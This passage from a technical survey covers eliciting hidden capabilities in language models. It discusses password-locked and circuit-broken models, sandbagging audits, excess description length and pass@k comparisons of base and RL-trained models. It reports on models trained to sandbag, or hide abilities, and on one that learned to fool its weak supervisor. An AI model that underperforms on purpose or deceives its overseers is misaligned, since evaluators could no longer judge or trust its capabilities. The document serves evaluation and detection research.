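In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tried to make password-locked models harder to unlock. They added *circuit breaking*, further training that changes the model's internal activations as well as its answers when the password is missing. According to Le and colleagues, the experiments showed that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but adding a steering vector to the activations could not. Only fine-tuning worked on code, and Hofstätter and colleagues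 recommended that evaluators use it.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on the Mistral models from that study. The table gives each method's accuracy. An "instruct" model is one its developer has already trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
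|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training a few attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

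On the two password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than prompting, the opposite of what Greenblatt and colleagues found. One likely reason is the number of demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments. If they also used four here, with one letter per answer, the demonstrations carried at most 8 bits on average.

Too few bits can't be the whole explanation, however. The last method used the same number of demonstrations as ordinary fine-tuning but trained only a few *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. It recovered far more from the password-locked models, and its results varied less between runs. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads by looking at how the model's activity changed when they wrote the start of its answer. This information from inside the model made up for some of what the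 demonstrations lacked.

Circuit breaking can make a skill very hard to recover without removing it. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model and recovered at most 19% of its hidden performance with any of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning. With the password, its accuracy was still within 4 points of the original model's. An evaluator who tried only those methods could easily have concluded that the skill was missing.

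The results for circuit-broken models depend partly on how researchers measure recovery. On one of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, Le and colleagues' method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they counted only 35% as real recovery. Some of the higher scores for circuit-broken models in the table may overstate recovery in the same way.

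### Unlocking larger models

Single demonstrations also worked on much larger models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, or hiding their abilities, and another team tried to identify which. Both sandbagging models came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when locked. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking puzzles that required tools.

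The investigators trained models on one correct solution written by a stronger Claude model. On every task they tried, this raised Cedar's score above the one it got with the password. They ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking puzzle, but doing so in a later test raised its score by about 36 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so most of the gain can't have come from removing the lock.

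Three of the models were not sandbagging, and some of them improved as well. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which led the investigators to conclude wrongly that it was sandbagging. They had also picked the stage of training with the largest improvement on the test, so chance probably inflated the gains of all the models. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect.

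Unlocking spread across tasks only in Cedar. Training it on a single science solution raised its hacking score by 17 points. Training Oak on other tasks barely raised its hacking score, presumably because its lock covered so little. The wide spread that Greenblatt and colleagues saw may therefore depend on the lock covering many kinds of problems from the start. An evaluator would need a demonstration of the exact task on which a model was hiding its skill.

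Good demonstrations may not exist for tasks beyond human experts. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested weak demonstrations and reinforcement learning on sandbagging models. Neither was reliable alone. Reinforcement learning usually taught the model to fool its weak supervisor, and even with ten problems whose answers had been checked, the model never produced enough correct answers to learn from. Training on the supervisor's demonstrations and then using reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. The weak demonstrations apparently reduced the sandbagging enough for the model to earn rewards it could learn from.

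### Why quick learning doesn't prove a hidden skill

Password-locked models show that very little training can bring out a skill a model already has. But a model could also learn a missing skill quickly if the skill takes few bits to describe, or if the model already has most of the skill's parts. Fast learning alone therefore doesn't show that the skill was already there.

In one of their tests, Taylor and colleagues had models play tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always responds to the same moves in the same way. After training on one winning game, most models scored close to 100%, including models with no hidden skill, because they only had to repeat the moves they had seen. A player who goes first chooses from nine squares, then seven, then five, then three, so the choices in a whole game take at most log₂(9 × 7 × 5 × 3), or about 10 bits. Ten bits could also select one of 1,024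 existing behaviors, but here the demonstration supplied the winning moves.

Neither one worked solution nor the sail problem can contain all of competition math. But if a model solves many new kinds of problems after seeing the worked solution, it might have known only the separate techniques beforehand and learned from the solution how to combine them. Experiments with password-locked models don't show how many demonstrations a model would need to learn this, because the training that locked those models included complete strong answers.

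## Excess description length: measuring what fine-tuning absorbs

The number of demonstrations is a crude measure of what a model learned from them, because some carry far more bits than others and the model may already have been able to predict most of their content. Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues developed for fine-tuning, counts bits instead. It is the sum of the model's losses on each answer just before training on it, minus the bits the finished model would need to encode the same number of new answers. The difference estimates how much the model absorbed that helps with new examples.

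### Sending the answers to someone with the same model

The first half of the calculation uses *prequential coding*, short for "predictive sequential" coding. Donoway and colleagues explain it with a story about two people. Alice has a set of problems and their correct answers, or *labels*. Bob has the problems but not the labels. Both have identical copies of the base model, and they have agreed on every detail of the training, including the random seed. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers. She could send him the weights, which might take billions of bits, but it is enough to send the labels:

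1. Alice and Bob each run their copy of the model on the first problem, which gives a probability for every possible label.
2. Alice encodes the correct label using those probabilities. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
3. Bob decodes the label using the same probabilities.
4. Both train their copies on the label in the same way, so the copies stay identical.
5. They move on to the next problem.

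If the model assigns the correct labels probabilities of 1/64, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 when their turns come, Alice sends 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12 bits. In practice, nobody has to send anything, because these numbers are the losses logged during the first pass through the data. Later passes add nothing to the total, because Bob already has the labels and can repeat the training himself.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) used this kind of code to show that large neural networks can compress data well. With a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it encoded the labels in about 4,100 bits, or 2.1% of their uncompressed size. Computing the code exactly would require training a new model from scratch after every label, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out, so researchers usually retrain only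 at intervals. EDL avoids this retraining by using the ordinary updates of a single training run. In 2020, Voita and Titov applied similar code lengths to language models, to measure how easily a second, smaller model could extract information from their internal representations.

### Subtracting what the model still can't predict

Some of Alice's 12 bits are of no use on new problems. Even the finished model may need 1 bit for every new label, for instance because two wordings of each answer are equally common. The second half of the calculation removes these bits:

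EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on the n labels, each measured before the model trains on that label, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If L is 1 bit, Alice's four labels give an EDL of 12 − 4 = 8 bits.

A second model might need 1,000 labels to reach the same final loss of 1 bit, with its loss averaging 3 bits per label during training. Its EDL is 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 bits. The two models end up predicting equally well, but the second had to absorb 250 times as much information.

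Researchers have tried subtracting other quantities from the same sum. Suppose the finished model in the four-label case has a loss of 0.25 bits on its training labels, and the best possible model would have a loss of 0.8 bits on new labels.

| Measure | What it subtracts from the 12 bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | The finished model's loss on the training labels, 4 × 0.25 | 11 bits |
| Surplus description length | The best possible loss on new labels, 4 × 0.8 | 8.8 bits |
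| EDL | The finished model's loss on new labels, 4 × 1 | 8 bits |

Whitney and colleagues introduced surplus description length in 2021. It depends on the best possible loss, which is usually unknown, so Donoway and colleagues replaced that loss with the one the trained model achieves.

Regret includes whatever the model memorizes. If the labels are 1,000 coin tosses and the model memorizes them all, each label takes 1 bit to encode at first and none at the end, so the regret is 1,000 bits. The EDL is at most zero, because the model still needs at least 1 bit for each new toss. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prefer regret because it needs no test set. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least as large as the information that the trained weights hold about the labels. Regret is therefore a better measure of everything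 training stored in the model, but EDL suits the question of elicitation better because it leaves out what the model can't use on new problems.

Across 540 image classifiers, Yang and colleagues found that regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because regret equals EDL plus n times that gap.

### Is EDL the size of what was learned?

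As with rewards, if Alice's full message is 12 bits long, it can lead to at most 2¹², or 4,096, different models. This doesn't count any information in the text of the problems, which Bob already has.

EDL itself sets no such limit, because the difference between two code lengths isn't the length of any actual message. Finzi and colleagues use nearly the same calculation, which they call a heuristic, to estimate epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Both the total and the amount subtracted are upper limits on the true minimum, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on anything. Even if a short description of the model exists, rebuilding the model from it might take far longer than the training did.

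Finzi and colleagues checked the heuristic against *requential coding*, which, unlike the heuristic, produces an explicit code for the model. A student model trains on text generated by a teacher model, and each step lengthens the code by roughly the KL divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's. The loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the requential code length, although the two methods ranked data sets similarly. A twofold or threefold difference in EDL therefore means little, but a hundredfold difference is probably real.

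### Elicitation and teaching as the data grows

Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation and teaching to differ in how EDL changes with the number of examples. For elicitation, suppose a model that knows French needs one example to recognize that it should translate into English. If the first label takes 10 bits to encode and later ones take none, the total EDL stays at 10 bits however many examples follow, and the EDL per example falls steadily.

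For teaching, they use a calculation based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons a person must buy to get a complete set. The task consists of K separate facts, and each example covers one of them at random. A fact the model hasn't seen costs Δ bits more than one it has. After n examples,

EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

For the arbitrary list of 5,000 French words, K is 5,000 and Δ is log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits.

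| Training examples | Share of words seen | EDL, no French before | EDL per example, no French before | EDL per example, French already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 290 bits | 0.57 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 5,000 | 63% | 16,200 bits | 3.2 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 8,950 | 83% | 32,800 bits | 3.7 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 61,400 bits | 1.2 bits | 0.0002 bits |

In teaching, the EDL per example rises until the model has seen most of the words, then falls as the examples become repetitive. The total levels off at about 61,400 bits, above the minimum of 54,200, because this learner treats every word separately and doesn't use the fact that no two French words share a partner.

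The low figure in the first row shows why EDL is informative only alongside performance. After 500 examples, the model has received about 5,850 bits and memorized nearly 500 words. But those words make up only a tenth of the test, so it would still need about 5,560 bits for 500 new examples. After ten examples, the EDL would be only about 0.1 bits, a hundredth of the 10 bits that elicited French from the other model. Ten examples taught this model almost nothing useful, and EDL is low both when teaching fails and when elicitation succeeds. A fair comparison therefore requires measuring how much EDL each model needs to reach the same performance.

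The experimental results match the predicted shapes. EDL per token fell steadily as the data grew when training elicited a skill, but rose at first when training taught one. The models Donoway and colleagues list are Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* reports results for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

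### Two controls

If EDL measures useful learning, it should vanish when there is nothing useful to learn. Donoway and colleagues report that it fell to nearly zero when they randomly shuffled the labels among the problems. So EDL does not simply grow with the amount of training.

EDL can be negative if training on random labels makes a model overconfident about new examples. Suppose a model memorizes 1,000 coin tosses and then predicts every new toss with 90% confidence. It is right half the time, so its average loss is about 1.74 bits per toss and the EDL is about −740 bits. The proof that EDL is never negative on average assumes that no training step increases the expected loss on new examples.

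The second control changed what a model knew before the main training. The experimenters taught it to multiply using operator notation, then trained it on a target task that required multiplication. The earlier multiplication training reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the EDL curve from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape.

This experiment is the best evidence for EDL as a test of elicitation, because the experimenters controlled whether the model had the relevant skill. Comparing tasks that seem familiar with tasks that seem new could confuse prior knowledge with difficulty. However, the experiment doesn't show that the target task needed less information overall, because the earlier lessons supplied some of that information and EDL counts only what the model absorbs after the chosen starting point.

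It also does not settle the hardest cases. After the lessons, the model could multiply but had not yet done so in the form the target task required. Learning to use that form took little information, so the curve looked like elicitation. A model that combined several known techniques into a method nobody had taught it might produce the same curve.

EDL also doesn't show how a model gets its answers, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. If a Qwen model had memorized a benchmark during pretraining, a few examples might be enough to make it recite the answers. The EDL would be low, as it would be if the examples had elicited good reasoning.

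### When the answer format hides the pattern

Many tasks require answers in a particular format, and models usually learn the format before the content. Suppose the model that knows no French must write "The English word is" before each translation, and that learning this takes 50 bits, nearly all from the first few examples. The EDL is about 5 bits per example after ten examples and falls to about 0.5 after 200, before climbing toward 3.7. A researcher who stopped at 200 examples would see the falling curve that elicitation produces, even though the model was learning French from scratch.

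Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer's tokens, or teaching the model the format beforehand. Either method works when the answer is a single word. Format and content are harder to separate in a page of mathematics, because writing out each step is part of the format but can also make the answer more accurate.

EDL also depends on the choice of test. If a model learns a rule that saves 5 bits per example on 1% of the test examples, its average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. Training could therefore give a model a dangerous skill and barely change its EDL on a broad test. An assessor worried about one skill needs a test made up mainly of examples that require it.

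### Dependence on the training method

EDL also depends on how efficiently the model learns. In an example from Donoway and colleagues, two training runs are identical except that one has a tenth of the other's learning rate. Both can reach the same final loss, but the slower run predicts badly for longer, and the extra losses raise its EDL. If the four-label model needed three labels at each stage instead of one, the losses would be 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Its EDL would be 36 − 12 = 24 bits instead of 8, although the skill and the starting model were the same.

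A slow start can also change the shape of the curve. If the loss falls in a straight line, EDL per example rises with the amount of data, which is supposed to be a sign of teaching. Any skill could briefly show this rise if the learning rate starts very low.

Donoway and colleagues regard the dependence as a real difference between training methods and advise using the same method throughout a comparison. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a learning rate that suits one model may be poor for another. An assessor learns more from the lowest EDL across several well-tuned methods, because it shows that so little information can be enough, whereas a high EDL may only mean that nobody has found a good way to train the model.

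Measurement error also makes small values hard to establish. The calculation multiplies the test loss by the number of training examples, so with 5,000 examples, an error of 0.01 bits per example in the test loss becomes an error of 50 bits, enough to hide a 10-bit elicitation effect. A researcher looking for such an effect can reduce this error by training on few examples and testing on many.

### How many bits fit in an adapter

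Dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters may also help distinguish elicitation from teaching. According to Donoway and colleagues, small adapters such as LoRA begin to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, these thresholds would be 30,000 to 300,000 bits for elicitation and over 3 million for teaching.

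The teaching figure is close to the capacity of 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in whole models. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, found that LoRA adapters also store a couple of bits per trained parameter. They found that the exact figure depends more on where the parameters are than on how many there are. An adapter that must store many new facts may run out of space.

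At 0.01 bits per parameter, an adapter has used only about half a percent of that capacity, so lack of space can't explain the elicitation figure. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open. Perhaps a small adapter can change the network in only a few ways, none of which fully brings out the skill. That would fit the finding in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training 10 to 100 random parameters, more than enough to store a 10-bit choice, recovered at most half of the performance gap.

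An assessor could use these figures by training adapters of several sizes and finding where they fall behind full fine-tuning. A threshold of 0.05 bits per parameter would suggest elicitation, 2 bits would suggest teaching, and 0.3 bits would fit neither. But the thresholds are empirical, and nobody has explained why they should hold for other models or tasks.

### How much one label can supply

A yes-or-no label can supply at most 1 bit on average about which of m rules is correct, not the log₂ m bits that Donoway and colleagues suggest. A rare label can supply more than 1 bit in a single case.

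The appendix to the EDL paper gives a more careful account, in which a label with k possible values adds log₂ k bits to EDL, while the learner's uncertainty about which of m rules is correct falls by log₂ m bits. But the appendix also assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that m/k rules predict each possible label. Together, these assumptions mean that m/k is 1, so the label must have as many possible values as there are rules, and the two bit counts can't differ.

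The EDL from a yes-or-no label can exceed log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If only one of 1,024 rules predicts "yes", Alice needs 10 bits to send a "yes". If that rule then predicts every later label perfectly, the EDL is also 10 bits. A "no" takes only 0.0014 bits to send and eliminates one rule.

For an ideal learner, the bits add up to the same total either way. Suppose it starts with m equally likely rules and drops each rule after its first wrong prediction. The probability it gives to a series of labels is the share of those m rules that predict the entire series. When one rule is left, that share is 1/m, so Alice has sent exactly log₂ m bits. With 1,024 rules, the total is 10 bits, whether they arrive in one rare "yes" or in ten labels that each halve the list. With the 5,000! possible word lists, it is about 54,200 bits.

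For this learner, EDL equals the number of bits needed to pick out the right behavior, which makes it a sensible measure of elicitation. A neural network will usually need more bits because gradient descent eliminates rules less efficiently.

### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define "task complexity" as the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. One way they build such a program is almost the same as prequential coding. They compress each batch of training examples using the current model, then train the model on that batch before moving to the next. The program contains the compressed examples and the code to decompress them and repeat the training.

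This count is stricter than EDL because the program must contain the problems as well as the answers. It also includes wording that doesn't help with new examples, so a 300-bit demonstration adds 300 bits even if only 10 of them mattered. But researchers can use whichever method gives the shortest program. In the tests of Olmo3-7B on grade-school math, compressed prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, compressed training examples at intermediate lengths, and added weights at the longest.

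The shortest programs contain even less information about the task than their lengths suggest. The Python code takes up 3,704 bits in the programs that use a prompt and 2,832 bits in those that train on compressed examples. So at most about 1,500 of the 4,358 bits that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K can have been a prompt or examples.

A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. At most about 1,160 of those bits can have been French or English text, compared with 54,200 for the 5,000-word list, so the program can't have taught the model French vocabulary on that scale.

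Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights. Their best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. The methods and training material were the same, so most of what the successful programs relied on must have come from pretraining.

Long programs are much weaker evidence of teaching. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score from the pretrained checkpoint. That is roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably contained a complete copy of the retrained model. The program's length measures the space needed for one way of storing the change, not how much the model learned.

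The same framework defines how much a model contributes to a task as the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that uses it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using this difference to judge whether releasing a model's weights would make a harmful task easier. The obstacle is finding the shortest program that does the task without any pretrained model.

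### Why reinforcement learning has no EDL yet

Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised fine-tuning and write that reinforcement learning would need further work. Bob could still reproduce Alice's reinforcement learning run. With the same weights and random seed, his copy of the model would generate the same answers as hers, so she would have to send only the rewards. If both knew the pass rate p, each reward would take H(p) bits on average.

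The subtraction used to compute EDL is a problem in reinforcement learning because a better model's rewards aren't necessarily easier to predict, whereas in supervised fine-tuning a better model needs fewer bits to encode new labels. If training raises the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5, the average number of bits needed to encode a reward rises from 0.08 to 1. Subtracting the final code length would then give a negative EDL for a fiftyfold improvement in pass rate. The final code length would also be zero both for a model that always succeeds and for one that always fails.

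Task complexity avoids this difficulty because it applies to a finished model, regardless of the training method. Morris and colleagues improved a model by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning, and the program for that model would contain those 13 numbers and the code that applies them to the weights.

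## Pass@k comparisons between a base model and its RL-trained version

EDL doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so researchers usually look for new skills in an RL-trained model by comparing its success rate with that of the base model, which gets many attempts at each problem. If the base model occasionally solves the problems that the trained model solves reliably, training may only have made an existing skill more dependable. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. For a single problem with pass rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

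### Estimating pass@k

Researchers don't know p and have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy result, because each problem then counts as either 0 or 1. The standard method, from the paper on OpenAI's Codex, draws a larger number n of answers, counts the c correct ones and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With n = 256, c = 2 and k = 16, it is (240 × 239) / (256 × 255), or 0.88, so pass@16 is 0.12.

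The estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the true value on average. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average, because each further success raises the estimate by less than the one before.

When k equals n, the estimator has the same weakness as the crude method, since one lucky success turns a 0 into a 1. A model with a pass rate of 1/256 on a problem fails all 256 attempts 37% of the time. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that 256 failures in a row justify 95% confidence only that the pass rate is below about 1.2%.

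### From pass rates to bits

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that the KL divergence of a model's correct answers from all its answers is −log₂ p bits, where p is the pass rate. For a pass rate of 1/256, the divergence is 8 bits, because removing the wrong answers makes every correct one 256 times as likely. No other way of always answering correctly has a lower divergence.

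Partial success costs less. By a formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), raising the pass rate from p to a costs at least

a log₂(a/p) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − p)) bits.

Going from 1/256 to one half takes about 3 bits, and going from 1/256 to 90% takes about 6.7.

We can therefore read a pass@k curve as a rough count of the problems within a given number of bits of certainty. With 256 attempts, a model solves a problem that is 6 bits from certainty 98% of the time, one that is 8 bits away 63% of the time, and one that is 10 bits away 22% of the time. Each doubling of k extends this range by one bit.

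The number of bits that training must supply can be far smaller than the sum of these distances. Suppose a model is 8 bits from certainty on each of 500 problems, for a total of 4,000 bits. If it solves them only when it works carefully, which it does in one answer out of 256, a single 8-bit choice in favor of careful work fixes all 500. If the problems instead depend on 500 unrelated facts, training may have to supply something for each one, even though the pass rates are the same.

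### How the curves can cross

A trained model can do better than its base model on one attempt and worse on many. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a pass rate of 5% on each. After training, the pass rates are 95% and 0%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 50.0% |
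| 256 | over 99.9% | 50.0% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts. This happens because training left the model unable to solve the second problem. The crossover would be the same whether the trained model solved the first problem with an old method or a new one. A real trained model might still solve the second problem once in a million attempts, which 256 samples would almost never reveal.

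### The comparison by Yue and colleagues

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS. They tested models in three areas, mostly using RL-trained versions that other teams had released.

| Area | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
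| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Math with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

They sampled up to 16,384 tokens per answer at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and drew only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Both models got the same prompt, without worked examples. For the largest values of k, they drew 128 answers per problem on most of the math tests and 1,024 on AIME and AMC, the two hardest to sample.

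The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their base models passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME scores, led by up to nearly 30 points at first but also lost their leads as k increased.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, sampling eight answers per problem, and kept 821 other problems for testing.

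| Steps of GRPO | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

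Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by 4.4. So most of the later progress was specific to the training problems.

Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently overtake trained ones at large k across all the benchmarks, but their figures better support the weaker claim that reinforcement learning greatly improved the first attempt and added little or nothing at k = 256. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, three slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six beat it on MATH-500, by at most 1.2 points.

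Yue and colleagues also measured how far each algorithm's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. On the test problems, the gap was between 41 and 45 points for all six algorithms. They treat this gap as room for improvement, since an ideal algorithm would train the model to solve on its first attempt every problem the base model can sometimes solve. That target may be out of reach, because some of the base model's successes in 256 attempts may be luck that no training could make reliable.

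### Solved problems and likely answers

A model that learned new ways of solving problems in training should solve some that its base model never does. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had missed.

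Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, using *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more likely answers. They concluded that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

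The test is too small for so broad a conclusion. It used two AIME problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model. Perplexity is also an average, so a few decisive tokens may barely change it. If the base model gives a probability of 1/1,000 to each of ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer, those ten make the answer about 100 bits less likely. That makes the answer far too unlikely to find by sampling, but raises the average by only 0.1 bits per token.

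### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A math checker grades only the final answer, so a model can pass by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including at least one correct answer. At large k, pass@k could therefore overstate how many problems the base model can solve.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with pass rates above 0% and below 5%. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. At least one correct answer had valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes get right without any reasoning. The base model then had valid reasoning for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case,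 and the trained model for four of six. The results for code show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the same check on a much larger scale. Their measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of thought several times.

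On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model by ordinary pass@k, but by CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which is newer than the base model's training data. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found valid solutions, the trained model's advantage was much less apparent. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the model was trained only on math problems with whole-number answers.

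They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and that the model uses each half the time. The average reward is then 0.55. Answers with correct reasoning get an average advantage of 0.35 and the others −0.35, so the update favors correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The argument fails where a flawed shortcut gives the right answer as often as correct reasoning does.

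The weak point of CoT-Pass@K is its judge model, which counts incomplete reasoning as incorrect and so could penalize a base model that skips steps. The judge was also distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model, so it may be more likely to accept reasoning in that style. Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgments by hand and tried several voting rules, but they tested only one trained model. Their AIME 2025 result is still good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates what a base model can do on hard problems with short answers. The result conflicts less with Yue and colleagues' manual checks than it seems to, because Yue and colleagues examined a smaller model and checked only whether each solved problem had at least one valid solution.

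### Which k to use

Luck matters more as k grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a probability test set with only 30 different answers, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. A random guess among 30 answers is right one time in 30 on average, which is 4.9 bits from certainty, so a base model that is 5 bits away on such a problem may just be guessing.

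Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called *Cover@τ*, the share of problems on which a model's pass rate is at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). Every threshold counts equally at k = 1, but at k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model succeeds at all.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on five kinds of math problems and tested on variants outside the training distribution. The base model had a pass rate of at least 20% on 14.9% of the problems and at least 80% on only 1.1%. After GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. The base model thus looks much weaker than the trained one at any threshold that excludes rare successes.

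But a high threshold measures reliability, which everyone agrees reinforcement learning improves. To find out whether the base model already had a skill, we need to count even rare successes, as long as they happen more often than they would by luck. A fairer comparison would set the threshold for each task just above the success rate of blind guessing, which is close to zero for a program with many unit tests and about 3% for the probability problems.

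### Loss of variety

A trained model may fall behind at large k because its attempts are too similar for the later ones to add much. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better at large k but still fell short of the base model, so lower entropy explains only part of the difference. Sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of 8 also helped a little. Penalizing the model for drifting away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

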